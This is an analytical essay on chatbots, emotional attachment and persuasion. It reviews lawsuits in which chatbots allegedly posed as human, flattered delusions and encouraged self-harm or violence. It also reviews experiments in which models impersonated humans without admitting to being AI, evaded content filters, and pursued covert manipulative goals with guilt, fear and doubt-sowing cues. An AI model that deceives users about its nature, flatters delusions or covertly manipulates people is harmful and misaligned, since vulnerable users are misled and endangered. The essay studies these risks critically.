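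The case does not fit any one of the three situations described earlier, because Meta openly offered Billie as an AI character, but the character claimed to be human, as a criminal's chatbot would. A user with impaired judgement might believe that repeated claim despite an AI label elsewhere on the screen.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long exchanges with a Character.AI persona based on Daenerys Targaryen from the television series *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's developer, its founders and Google that October. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025), she alleged that the developer had programmed its chatbots to pose as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover.

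*Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) reprints parts of the chats included in Judge Anne Conway's May 2025 opinion. In one exchange, Setzer promises not to hurt himself, "just for you", and asks the character for the same promise. The character agrees, then asks him for another. He says he will do anything, and it tells him to stay faithful and not to entertain the romantic or sexual interest of other women.

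That is a direct romantic request from the chatbot. The same passage suggests that affection had also protected Setzer. His first words read like an answer to a plea not to harm himself, and he gave his love for the character as his reason to stay alive. If so, the same relationship gave him a reason both to live and to withdraw from other people.

His parents later took away his phone, but he found a way to reach the chatbot anyway, which is a sign of attachment. In the last exchange the court quotes, he promised to come home to the character and said he loved it. It asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what it would say if he could come right now, and it urged him to. Moments later he fatally injured himself, and he died within about an hour.

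The chatbot's last message is harder to interpret than the demand for fidelity. On its own, it could be a message from a lover to a partner who is travelling. Setzer was the first to use "come home" in the quoted exchange, and what he meant by it is clear only from what he did next. But he had discussed hurting himself with the same character before, so there had been some warning.

It is also unclear what false belief he held, if any. He may have thought he could join Daenerys after death. Or he may have known that she was fictional and wanted to be with her anyway, in a world he found less cruel than his own. In that case, telling him again that she wasn't real would have done little.

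Character.AI and Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, partly on the ground that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. Judge Conway was not prepared to accept that at this early stage, saying the companies had failed to explain why words "strung together by an LLM" are speech. She let most of the claims go ahead, including wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She also allowed the family to treat the app as a product, which matters because product liability law generally doesn't cover services.

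Rinkerman stresses that the ruling concerned only whether the allegations were adequate, not whether they were true. No trial followed, and no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. Angelo reports that Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle this and several similar suits, and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The terms were not public by March. The case is often cited as a legal landmark, and it is one on the limited question of what a family may sue for.

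### Christian Faith Madison and later lawsuits

The family of Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old from Alabama, sued OpenAI in California in June 2026, a year after she died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged her grandiose religious delusions and thereby her death (Dupré, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman*). OpenAI did not reply to Dupré's request for comment.

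Madison had started using ChatGPT in December 2024 for emails and expenses, and her relationship with it deepened as they talked more. The model, GPT-4o, had a reputation for sycophancy. It told her that she was prophetic rather than delusional, and that the death she was considering was a surrender, not suicide.

Madison's family describes a growing bond with the chatbot, followed by a delusion, encouragement and death. But the reported claims are about religion, and they don't show who first suggested that she had a prophetic role. In both her case and Gavalas's, the chatbot allegedly described death as a passage to something better. The promise to him was reunion with a lover, while the promise to her was religious. If both accounts are accurate, a romantic promise was only one way to make the idea attractive.

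Madison's was one of more than two dozen suits alleging that long conversations with ChatGPT had harmed users or people around them. A North Carolina couple have also sued Google over the version of Gemini on their 13-year-old daughter's school-issued laptop. They say that the girl, who had been healthy, developed a "life-threatening obsession" and that Gemini coached her in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. An obsession needn't be romantic, so this may not be a case of harm from love.

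### Harm where romance was not the main theme

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old from Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. He had been talking to ChatGPT, which he named "Bobby", about a conspiracy against him. According to The Decoder, the chatbot agreed that his mother was behind it and interpreted receipts as coded messages.

Soelberg had posted many of these conversations online. Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions* reports that journalists found dozens of hours of material, and calls this the first known killing linked to an AI chatbot. No lawyer chose which logs became public, although Soelberg presumably posted the conversations that he thought proved him right.

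Adams's heirs have sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* also lists a federal suit over the killings, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, which began in late December 2025. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it would review the filings.

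The dangerous belief in this case was about his mother. If he thought she was plotting against him, fear and anger gave him enough motive to act without being in love with Bobby. But he had named the chatbot and spent long hours with it, so he may well have been attached to it as a friend. His case suggests that a chatbot can contribute to violence without a romance, though the closeness may still have made a difference.

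A lawsuit from April 2026 is a better test, because the man it describes used ChatGPT partly as a writing tool. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, says that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to produce false clinical-style reports that portrayed her as abusive and mentally unwell, and that he sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. She also says that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

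In this case, it was the user who asked the chatbot for help in harming someone. ChatGPT allegedly agreed with him and wrote long, official-looking documents faster than he could have alone. The harassment stemmed from his relationship with a woman he had dated, not from attachment to the chatbot, so a ban on affectionate chatbots would not have helped her.

The suit also alleges that OpenAI deactivated the man's account after flagging it for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and that a human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it. The account included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". Doe says that she later reported him and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict him.

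Police eventually arrested the man, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. OpenAI said it was reviewing the suit, had suspended the relevant accounts, and had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

### What follows from individual cases

One well-documented case would be enough to show that attachment to a chatbot can lead a person to act on its requests, and the Gavalas transcripts come close to providing one. If the quotations are accurate, Gemini told a man it loved him and asked him to do dangerous things for the sake of that love, and he tried to do them. In its public statements, Google emphasises the reminders and hotline referrals but doesn't deny that Gemini wrote the other messages.

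The details of the acts are also evidence of what caused them. Gavalas had no apparent reason to visit a storage facility near an airport, or to look for a robot in a truck, except that Gemini had told him to. Even if he was already becoming psychotic, the chatbot very probably determined where he went and what he looked for. Chail, by contrast, had chosen his target before he began talking to Sarai.

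But that is different from causing the harm overall. Without Gemini, Gavalas might have recovered from his divorce, or he might have developed a different delusion and come to harm because of it. We can't tell which from the transcripts, because they record only what happened with the chatbot. Setzer's case is even harder to judge, because the relationship may have kept him alive for a time before it contributed to his death.

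These cases also can't be used to estimate how often attached users come to harm. OpenAI's figures imply that ChatGPT has about 800 million weekly users, and dividing two dozen lawsuits by that number would give a tiny, almost meaningless rate. A case becomes public only if someone finds the logs, connects them with the harm, and is willing to talk to a lawyer or a journalist. Gavalas's father found his son's logs by searching a computer. Other families may never look, and people who survive may be too ashamed to tell anyone that they obeyed a chatbot. The true number of cases is probably larger than the number of lawsuits, but nobody knows by how much.

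There is also a bias in the other direction, toward overstating chatbots' influence. Among hundreds of millions of people, some will become psychotic or die by suicide in any given week, and many of them will recently have talked to a chatbot. A few of those conversations will look terrible afterwards even if they made no difference. Lawyers choose the cases with the worst messages, and cases in which a chatbot talked someone out of an act don't lead to lawsuits. Collecting more logs doesn't remove this bias if the people who supply them come forward because they were harmed, as the 19 users in Moore and colleagues' study did.

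A trial would settle some factual questions, such as who wrote what first and what the company knew, but not necessarily the causal one. In California, a defendant's negligence counts as a cause if it was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm, according to the decisions Ayanian cites. A jury could therefore find Google liable even if it thought the divorce and a developing psychosis had also contributed. It would not have to decide whether Gemini's declarations of love or its invented evidence did more to get Gavalas into his car.

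## Whether a chatbot posing as a person can win trust and compliance

Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment in which the same people talked to a chatbot and a human, and both asked them for something. The participants thought both partners were people, as victims of romance-baiting think of the scammer. A court can't make a comparison like this for Gavalas, because it can't find out what he would have done if a human stranger had sent him Gemini's messages. The researchers also interviewed scam workers, partly to find out how much of the fraud AI already does.

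### AI in the scam compounds

The interviews took place between 2022 and 2025. Of the 145 insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The five victims came from a Chinese peer-support group. The researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and for safety they took notes instead of recording the interviews. This approach favours people who got out and were willing to talk, though there may be no better way to study these compounds from the inside.

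According to the paper's abstract, 87% of scam labour is conversational work that a language model could readily take over. That figure comes only from the Myanmar division of about 300 people. The researchers mapped the division from floor plans that trafficking victims sketched and staffing data that its personnel department confirmed. The figure is a good measure of the share of workers who made contact and built trust in that division, but applying it to the whole industry is a guess.

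The evidence better supports the idea that a model could do this work. The work is nearly all text, and operators follow scripts. One survivor said workers "just had to copy and paste". Most insiders (127 of 145) also described the handover to a senior operator as routine, so a syndicate could automate one stage without changing the others.

The researchers began asking specifically about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They routinely used it to polish the tone of messages, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. One worker who spoke no English found it much better than Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. Compounds also used face-swapping software for short video calls, which let a whole team share one persona.

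Other uses were less common. Some compounds used models to write opening messages or kept collections of prompts that worked well, and a few were testing a system where one worker ran several conversations at once. Nobody described a compound that had automated all of the trust-building. Insiders said the main obstacle was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model's output. They also said managers kept the final stage for senior staff, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

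Gressel and colleagues expect the first two stages to become fully automated as models get cheaper and police raid more compounds. At the time of the interviews, however, a victim who received affectionate messages written by ChatGPT was usually dealing with a human who had decided what to ask for and pasted in the reply.

### The seven-day experiment

To test whether a chatbot could build trust on its own, the researchers recruited volunteers from a university community for what they called a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer had to spend at least 15 minutes a day chatting with each of two partners on WhatsApp. One partner was a person who worked at the university, and the other was a chatbot posing as an Indian professional in their early thirties. The chatbot ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o for some tasks, inside software that made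 it text like a human and remember earlier days.

Both partners were of the opposite gender to the participant and followed a week-long plan based on scammers' playbooks, but the conversations stayed platonic. The chatbot began with icebreakers and moved on to more personal subjects. On the fourth day it claimed to have a fever to win sympathy. On the fifth it mentioned it was helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on the seventh it asked the participant to download and review the app. The human partner recommended a puzzle app. Both apps were harmless, and installing one stood in for signing up to a fake trading platform.

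In a survey at the end, participants reported more trust in the chatbot overall (p = 0.007). A gap at least this large would appear less than 1% of the time if people trusted both partners equally. The difference was clearest on emotional trust, such as whether the participant could confide in the partner (p = 0.004). The chatbot also scored higher on felt connection (p = 0.020) and on reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise, though the difference in reliability was less certain (p = 0.076).

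Participants also sent the chatbot between 70% and 80% of their messages. One called its company "almost addictive", and another said it was a very good listener. When the two partners made their requests, 46% of participants complied with the chatbot and 18% with the human.

### Ten people against four

Only 22 people completed the study, so 46% is ten people and 18% is four. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but don't report a test of it. Because every participant received both requests, the right test requires knowing how many people installed both apps, which they don't report either.

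McNemar's exact test, which is meant for paired answers like these, gives a p-value of about 0.03 if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the chatbot. If only three of them did, it rises to 0.07, and if none did, to 0.18. Only the first case meets the conventional threshold of 0.05. The gap may well be real, but a difference of six people is too small to be confident about it.

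Another ten people enrolled but withdrew, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest. If those ten count as refusals, compliance falls to 31% for the chatbot and 12.5% for the human. The chatbot still leads because everyone who withdrew had been assigned both partners. But the "nearly half" who complied were drawn only from people who kept up a daily task for a week, and many of a real scammer's targets stop replying long before that.

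The two requests also differed in ways that could explain some of the gap. The chatbot asked participants, as a favour, to try an app that it had supposedly helped to improve and had mentioned two days earlier. The human used a different pretext and a different kind of app. People may be more willing to help with a friend's project than to try a puzzle, or they may prefer productivity apps. The researchers could have ruled this out by having each partner recommend each app to half the participants.

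Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants an unusual reason to say yes. Their request could easily look like another study task, and the university's involvement would make the app seem safe. This makes 46% a poor estimate of how many people would install an app for a stranger, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot did better.

The human partners were also weaker competition than real scammers. They had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal jobs, whereas a worker in a scam compound may have months of practice and faces threats of violence for missing quotas. Gressel and colleagues accept that real operators might do better. Some of the chatbot's advantage may also have come from having more time for each participant. A fraudster would still benefit from this, because unlimited time is one of the main attractions of using a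 chatbot.

Some features of the study probably made the chatbot look less dangerous than it would be in practice. Most participants had degrees and were likely to be comfortable online, whereas scammers look for people who are lonely and not very sceptical. Real scams often last for months. Both models were released before mid-2025, and newer ones may be better at winning trust and compliance.

No one appears to have published a replication, but the result is already cited as if it were settled. In *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, Ashraf (2026) calls it "direct empirical evidence" that generative AI outperforms human operators at winning trust and compliance. His summary of the experiment omits the number of participants and the fact that the human operators worked at a university.

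Ashraf proposes a further test using records of real frauds. He predicts that people will comply more often in scams that involve AI and last several days than in scams with a single contact. Even if he is right, the extra days, rather than the AI, could explain the difference. Records of fraud also leave out most of the people who ignored the scammer, since they had little to report.

### How far the participants got

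The experiment covers parts of all four steps from attachment to act, but only in mild forms. Participants liked and trusted the chatbot after a week, which could be the start of an attachment. The survey didn't measure whether they kept seeking it out after the study ended or were distressed to lose it, though one participant wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

The researchers had already led participants to expect two people, so the chatbot only had to maintain the false belief that it was human. It did so even when it forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice. A few participants briefly suspected it, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses.

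When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a fact as obvious once you know it. But the participants hadn't yet been told which partner was the AI, and guessing would have given about 11 correct answers. They must have noticed differences between the two partners but had no reason to take them as signs of a machine until they were told there was one. The deception therefore seems more fragile than Gressel and colleagues suggest. But someone on a dating app has no human partner to compare the chatbot with, and nobody to tell them that one of their matches is a machine.

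The last two steps, the request and the act, did happen, but installing a free app takes only a minute. People need a much stronger reason to send a stranger their savings, and the experiment had no equivalent of the fake trading platform that helps provide one.

It also isn't clear that trust led people to install the app. The study compares the totals for the two partners, so it can't show whether the participants who trusted the chatbot most were the ones who did as it asked. Some may have agreed out of politeness.

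### Safeguards that did not work

The researchers also tested two kinds of protection, and both failed. AI developers generally say their models should admit to being AI when someone asks, but models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic playing the study's persona didn't do so in any trial. Content filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta didn't correctly identify any of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. One filter flagged almost a fifth of them, but only because it mistook harmless messages for things such as harassment.

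A language model wrote the test conversations, and experts on these scams reviewed 40% of them, so the filters might do somewhat better or worse on real ones. The problem is probably general, though, because a romance scam can consist almost entirely of friendly messages until money comes up. The researchers reported their findings to the companies in August 2025, and the companies may have changed their models and filters since.

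### What the fraud figures show

Criminals use AI in romance fraud, but official figures give little indication of how often. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) separately counted complaints that mention AI for the first time. It received 23,159 complaints about romance and confidence fraud that year and puts the losses at $929 million (IC3, 2026). According to the trade publication PPC Land, $19 million of this, or about 2%, came from complaints that mentioned AI.

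The real share is almost certainly higher, because IC3 counts AI only when the complainant mentions it. A man who thought he was writing to a woman in the beauty industry may eventually learn that she was a scammer, but he is unlikely to learn that ChatGPT wrote her messages. PPC Land reports that 78% of the 3,780 cryptocurrency investment fraud victims contacted by an FBI operation in 2025 had not even realised they were being scammed.

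Much romance-baiting is probably missing from the romance category as well. The victim loses money on a fake investment, so the complaint may be recorded as investment fraud. Losses in that category were $8.6 billion, including $632 million from complaints that mentioned AI. In describing cryptocurrency investment fraud, the FBI mentions contact through dating apps and also compounds that use trafficked workers. But these AI figures don't show what the AI was used for, and they cover fake videos, cloned voices and chatbots together.

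British figures don't show how many scams involve AI. In *Romance fraudsters stole £119.6m in 2025*, an article for the consumer organisation Which?, Ramsey gives 12,093 reports of dating scams over 13 months. She cites a National Crime Agency estimate that people report only 14% of frauds, and shame may make the rate even lower for romance fraud. One American fraud victim in Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family.

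Even a complete count of frauds involving AI wouldn't show that AI made them more successful. If every scam compound uses ChatGPT, all their victims will count as victims of AI-assisted fraud, including those a human could have fooled alone. To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to know how many targets a compound contacted, and what share of them paid, before and after it adopted AI. The syndicates may well keep these records but don't publish them.

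### When people know it is a machine

All of this evidence is about people who thought they were talking to a human. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that belief matters by varying what participants were told about their partner. The 492 participants, students at German universities, answered a series of questions online and read a partner's answer to each question after giving their own. The partner was always the same gender as the participant, and the exchange was friendly, not romantic.

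Participants read prewritten answers instead of talking with a live partner. Half read answers from other students, and the rest read answers that PaLM 2, a Google language model, had written in the role of fictional students. Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to the partner on a nine-point scale.

When participants who believed their partner was human discussed personal subjects, such as their most treasured memory, they felt closer to the model (4.48) than to the students (3.85). With small talk the students scored higher (4.33 against 3.82), though that difference could be chance. Kleinert and colleagues found that the model's personal answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and that participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. A student might hesitate to tell a stranger about a painful memory, but the model had no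 such reason to hold back because its memories were invented.

This supports the trust result in the seven-day experiment. The sample was much larger, and because all the answers were written in advance, the model's advantage couldn't have come from replying more often or being available all day.

The researchers then showed other participants the same personal answers but labelled the partner as an AI. Average closeness was 3.72 with this label and 4.17 when participants thought the partner was human. Participants also wrote less when the partner was labelled as an AI, about 182 words compared with 198. Because the answers were the same, the differences must come from what participants believed about their partner.

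But the drop was fairly small. Closeness to a partner labelled as an AI still rose by about one point during the conversation, compared with 1.2 points for a partner labelled as human. The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which goes further than the evidence because the test of whether the label changed the model's advantage over the students was inconclusive (p = 0.155).

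People can feel close to something they know is a machine, at least after 15 minutes of friendly questions. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) also found that people felt closer to an AI when it was warmer. It is much less certain that they would do what it asked. Kleinert and colleagues planned to measure trust with a game in which participants could give real money to their partner, but nearly half gave the maximum. This left too little variation to compare the groups, so the researchers dropped the analysis. The seven-day experiment asked participants to install an app, but it had no group that knew about the AI. Neither study shows how many people would have installed the app for a chatbot that admitted what it was.

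Disclosure would probably reduce compliance with a request for money more than it would reduce closeness. A person can feel listened to by a machine, but much of what a romance scammer offers depends on being human. A scammer can claim to have made money on the platform, and can promise to move to the victim's city and build a life together. One victim whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed had refused to invest for a long time, but described gradually giving in as the scammer talked about a shared future like this. A chatbot that admits to being a program can't credibly say either of these things. It could still give investment advice, but the user would need some other reason to believe it, such as a general faith in what AI knows.

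It also matters when people find out that they are talking to an AI. The German students knew about the label before they started, so they had no earlier trust to lose, unlike a fraud victim who finds out after several weeks. The seven-day experiment was well suited to studying this. In the final survey, Gressel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have responded differently if they had known about the AI, but they don't report the answers.

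An AI label doesn't guarantee that people will understand what they are talking to, either, as Thongbue Wongbandue's journey to meet Big sis Billie showed. Even if they do understand, the label may not protect them. Gavalas went to the storage facility because Gemini had told him that it needed a body because it was a machine, so reminding him that it was one would not have contradicted his reason for going.

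## Whether feeling or information does the persuading

People's feelings of closeness and trust towards a chatbot don't show whether it changed their minds. Other researchers have measured changes of mind directly, in much larger experiments, usually about politics or money. Their results mostly favour the view that chatbots persuade by supplying information. But these experiments involved strangers and small sums, so they show less about love than about persuasion in general.

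### Chatbots against champion debaters

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The first three were about political opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated the position again. The persuader was either a human or one of six chatbots, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other participants chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political as a baseline.

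The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, since the best performers in most groups won up to £1,000 and the debaters chose the policy positions that everyone argued for. The table shows how far each group moved opinion towards the assigned position, compared with the baseline.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week with the issues | 6.9 |
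| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research in total | 9.7 |
| Chatbots | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 13 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the chatbots' average, so the chatbots' lead didn't depend on a few weak human persuaders. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

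For the coaching, the debaters used a tool that let them practise against the chatbot and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

### Slower and shorter messages

The chatbots wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. In the second experiment, the researchers limited some chatbots to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the chatbots' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

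Across the experiments, the average number of claims made by each of 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, also accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinion. Counting only accurate claims reduced this to 75%, so the false claims seem to have persuaded people too. The proportion of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 is perfect) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied.

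This is good evidence that information matters, but it isn't conclusive. The restriction changed the speed, length and content of the messages all at once. Participants' ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation also fell by between six and seven points, a little over half as much as their ratings of the arguments. Some of the drop in persuasiveness could have come from this loss of rapport.

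The debaters' figures also suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, so the debaters must have gone from about three claims to between four and five. They were still as persuasive as a restricted chatbot that made about 12. They may have chosen better claims, or persuaded people partly in some other way, such as by being likeable.

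A more basic problem with using these experiments to compare feeling with information is that the researchers never tested a chatbot that relied on feeling. Because of an earlier paper, they told every chatbot in the opinion experiments to persuade by giving information.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The earlier paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, also had Hackenburg as first author and appeared in *Science* in 2025. It found that giving information was the most effective strategy for changing political attitudes, and that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was. According to Akbulut and colleagues, its main conclusion was that the factual richness of the replies mattered more than model size or whether the model tailored its messages to the individual.

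The finding on tailoring is especially relevant to love because a lover knows what their partner wants and fears, and could use that knowledge to persuade them. If tailoring adds little, this advantage may be smaller than it seems. But the evidence is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones, and suggest that the two groups may have defined and carried out personalisation differently. Neither result is strong evidence about a companion that has listened to someone's confidences for a year, because the person may also care what that companion thinks of them.

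### From opinions to donations

People can change their opinion without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in their fourth experiment. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and had them compete against Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers told the chatbot to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. After talking for about ten minutes, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

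Compared with a chat about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to the chatbot raised it by about 21p. So a chatbot can get people to give up a small amount of money without having any relationship with them.

It is less clear that facts were the reason. Participants rated the chatbot above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, including stirring emotion and making people expect to regret not giving. They also found it more empathetic. The largest difference was in how much it had helped them form a concrete plan to give. The researchers point out that people who felt convinced may have rated everything about the conversation more highly. The ratings therefore don't show that emotion caused the donations, but the experiment doesn't rule that out either.

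The effects mostly faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered the political questions, the chatbots' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a typical gap of ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and those who had talked to the chatbot no longer gave detectably more.

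This fading matters less for companion chatbots, because their users come back. Repetition might sustain or strengthen a belief, but it might also make people tired of hearing it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested single conversations and recommend that others study repeated ones.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues studied emotional pressure more directly. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in separate experiments about public policy, finance and health.

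Participants first gave an opinion on a scale, such as how to divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third then read one-sided information cards, and the rest talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave Gemini a covert goal in every conversation, such as getting the participant to prefer the risky fund. They also told Gemini to use particular manipulative cues with half of the participants who talked to it.

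Afterwards everyone gave their opinion again and had the chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a small bonus to a campaign group. In the finance and health experiments, they could ask to see an adviser. They could also invest bonus money in their chosen strategy in the finance experiments, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement in the health experiments. Participants didn't know that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

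#### How to read an odds ratio

The researchers report their results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the number of people it happened to divided by the number it didn't happen to. Suppose five out of ten people change their minds after talking to a chatbot, and two out of ten do after reading cards. The odds are 5/5 = 1 for the chatbot and 2/8 = 0.25 for the cards, so the odds ratio is 1/0.25 = 4. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot and the cards worked equally well.

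In this example, an odds ratio of 4 means that two and a half times as many people changed their minds, not four times as many. The largest effect in the DeepMind study also looks bigger as an odds ratio. When Gemini had instructions to manipulate, 316 of 644 people (49%) in the finance experiments became much more committed to the fund they already preferred, compared with 99 of the 588 people (17%) who read cards. The odds ratio is 4.76, but the result was about three times as common with the chatbot.

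The table gives the odds ratios for each outcome in pairs. The first number is for conversations in which the researchers asked for manipulative cues, and the second is for those in which Gemini had only a covert goal.

| Outcome, compared with reading cards | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing belief became much stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
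| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or invested bonus money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Gemini changed beliefs more than actions. In the finance experiments, 62% of people invested some of their bonus after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 52% of those who read cards. This difference is real but much smaller than the effect on beliefs. Talking to Gemini had no clear effect on donations in the policy experiments, or on either kind of action in the health experiments. Many people evidently do not reach the last of the four steps.

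These numbers also don't measure manipulation alone, because talking to Gemini differed from reading cards in many ways. The researchers suggest that a conversation may have helped people understand the technical details of the funds. Comparing the two kinds of conversation is a better way to measure what manipulation added.

#### More cues, similar results

The researchers looked for eight kinds of manipulative cue. Six were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and "othering and maligning", which means blaming or disparaging another group. The other two were attempts to make users doubt the people and institutions around them, or doubt their own perception. Another language model read Gemini's replies in the policy experiments and marked those that contained a cue.

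At least one manipulative cue was detected in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked Gemini to use them and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Although such replies were more than three times as common in the first group, none of the four outcomes in the policy experiments differed detectably between the two groups. If emotional pressure were the main reason people changed their minds, that increase should have made a noticeable difference.

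The evidence outside politics is less clear. In three of the eight comparisons in finance and health, including both belief outcomes in health, the effect was larger when the researchers had asked for cues. But they counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we don't know how much the cues contributed. The two groups' instructions also differed in other ways. When Gemini had only a covert goal, the researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive people.

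The eight cues also leave out most of what makes a chatbot seem loving, including compliments and declarations of affection. So even if guilt and fear add little to persuasion, the same may not be true of tenderness.

#### Why the correlations are hard to interpret

Participants were less likely to change their beliefs or do what Gemini urged in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear. They were more likely to change their beliefs where it disparaged other people or raised doubts about the participant's surroundings. In a similar case, Gemini allegedly told Jonathan Gavalas that his father might be an informant.

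The researchers didn't randomly assign cues to conversations. Gemini's wording depended partly on what the participant wrote, so the participant's attitude could explain both the cue and the result. The findings therefore don't establish that guilt backfires or that sowing doubt works.

Suppose Gemini tries to persuade a woman to support facial recognition cameras. She rejects its arguments about solving crimes, so it tries to frighten her with what might happen to her children, and she still says no. The appeal to fear is associated with failure here because Gemini used it on someone who was already hard to persuade. Another participant might say that newspapers exaggerate the danger of the cameras, and Gemini agrees that newspapers can't be trusted. If he ends up supporting the cameras, as he probably would have anyway, sowing doubt will look effective.

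The model that marked the cues was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set that included many borderline ones. The researchers also tested many combinations of cue and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, so a few of the associations may be due to chance. To find out what guilt does, they would need to add appeals to guilt to randomly chosen conversations and keep everything else as similar as possible.

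### Chatbots with hidden goals

In two other experiments, chatbots had hidden goals. The results were similar and included some evidence about pleasanter kinds of emotional influence. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people made hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an unnecessarily elaborate product or blaming oneself for a conflict.

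Participants discussed the decisions with one of three chatbots. The first tried to help them, the second had a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of goal and a list of established psychological tactics. In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 28% of cases with the first chatbot, 61% with the second and 60% with the third. (The paper's abstract gives 36% for the first and 62% for the second.) In the personal decisions, the figures were 13%, 42% and 42%.

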